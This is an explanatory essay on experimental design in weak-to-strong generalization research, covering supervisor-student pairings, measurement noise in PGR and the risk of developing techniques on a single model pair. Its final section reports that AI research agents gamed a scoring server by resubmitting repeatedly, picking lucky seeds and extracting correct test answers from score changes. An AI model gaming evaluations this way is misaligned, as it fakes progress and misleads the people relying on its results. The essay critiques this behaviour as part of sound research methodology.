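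The best design pairs each of several supervisors with each of several students on every task. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* pairs four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong ones of 7 to 9 billion, giving 12 pairs, on 15 language tasks. It also measures the similarity between the supervisor and the untrained student on a validation set, and tests whether similarity predicts the improvement on the test set. Similarity would be a natural variable to add to the regression, because the floor and the ceiling don't show which questions the models get right.

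The 12 pairs still provide only four floors and three ceilings per task. Students with the same supervisor inherit some of the same errors, so the pairs are not 12 independent observations. A mixed-effects model can account for this by giving each supervisor, student model and task its own random adjustment, but estimates based on three or four models of each kind will be rough.

Testing only some pairings of weak and strong models makes it hard to tell which model caused a difference in results. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when the two models were closer in size. For example, a 7-billion-parameter student improved more with a 7-billion-parameter supervisor than with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Only the supervisor changed in this comparison, although the larger supervisor also leaves fewer points to recover. The paper also concludes that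 larger strong models improve more. Its example compares a 7-billion-parameter student supervised by a 3-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter student supervised by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Both models changed, so the better supervisor may have caused some of the difference.

If measurement noise makes the measured floor too high, the measured gain and gap are both too small, and PGR is usually too low. A plot of PGR against the floor can therefore slope downwards even if r is constant. Noise in W and C also distorts their estimated coefficients in a regression. For example, if a single predictor has a true standard deviation of 2 points and a measurement error of 1.26 points, the estimated slope would be about 28% too small. Researchers can reduce this bias with larger test sets or correct for it using the known standard errors.

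A straight line may also fit badly over a wide range of scores, and then the regression needs a different scale or nonlinear terms. Another approach is to convert each gain into the extra computing power that would have produced it.

### Techniques developed on one pair

The assumption is especially risky when researchers search for the technique with the highest PGR on one pair of models, because the search favours methods that suit those models. Wen and colleagues gave their AI agents a single pair, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as student. The mathematics and coding tests mentioned earlier used the same two models, so they show how well the methods transferred to other tasks, not to other models.

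A second method worked on mathematics but, unlike the agents' best method, failed on coding. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the method's heavy reliance on the strong model's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker for code. The fraction it recovered therefore depended on the strong model's zero-shot ability, which neither W nor C measures directly.

The only test on a much more capable model used Claude Sonnet 4 and found no clear gain. The method used there estimates which weak labels are wrong by comparing them with the strong model's own preferences between two answers. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they did not elicit the preferences properly, since they only asked the model for a one-token choice. They did not try letting it reason first. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method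 cannot work on larger models, but it gives no reason to expect the small pair's PGR of 0.78 on them.

Methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed with the small models, but Wen and colleagues think they might work with more capable ones. A search on the pair of small models would discard these methods.

Some of the agents' tactics could raise PGR without improving the use of weak labels. The agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. In an extreme case, one kept trying random seeds, selected the best model and used it to train the next. Others extracted correct answers from the score. With W and C fixed, each additional correct answer raises PGR, so an agent could change one prediction, resubmit and see whether the score went up. The agents did this for the five test examples they were least sure about. Wen and colleagues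 recommend developing methods on several datasets and then testing them on entirely new ones. Testing whether r is a property of the technique would also require new pairs of models, with the method fixed before anyone sees their scores.
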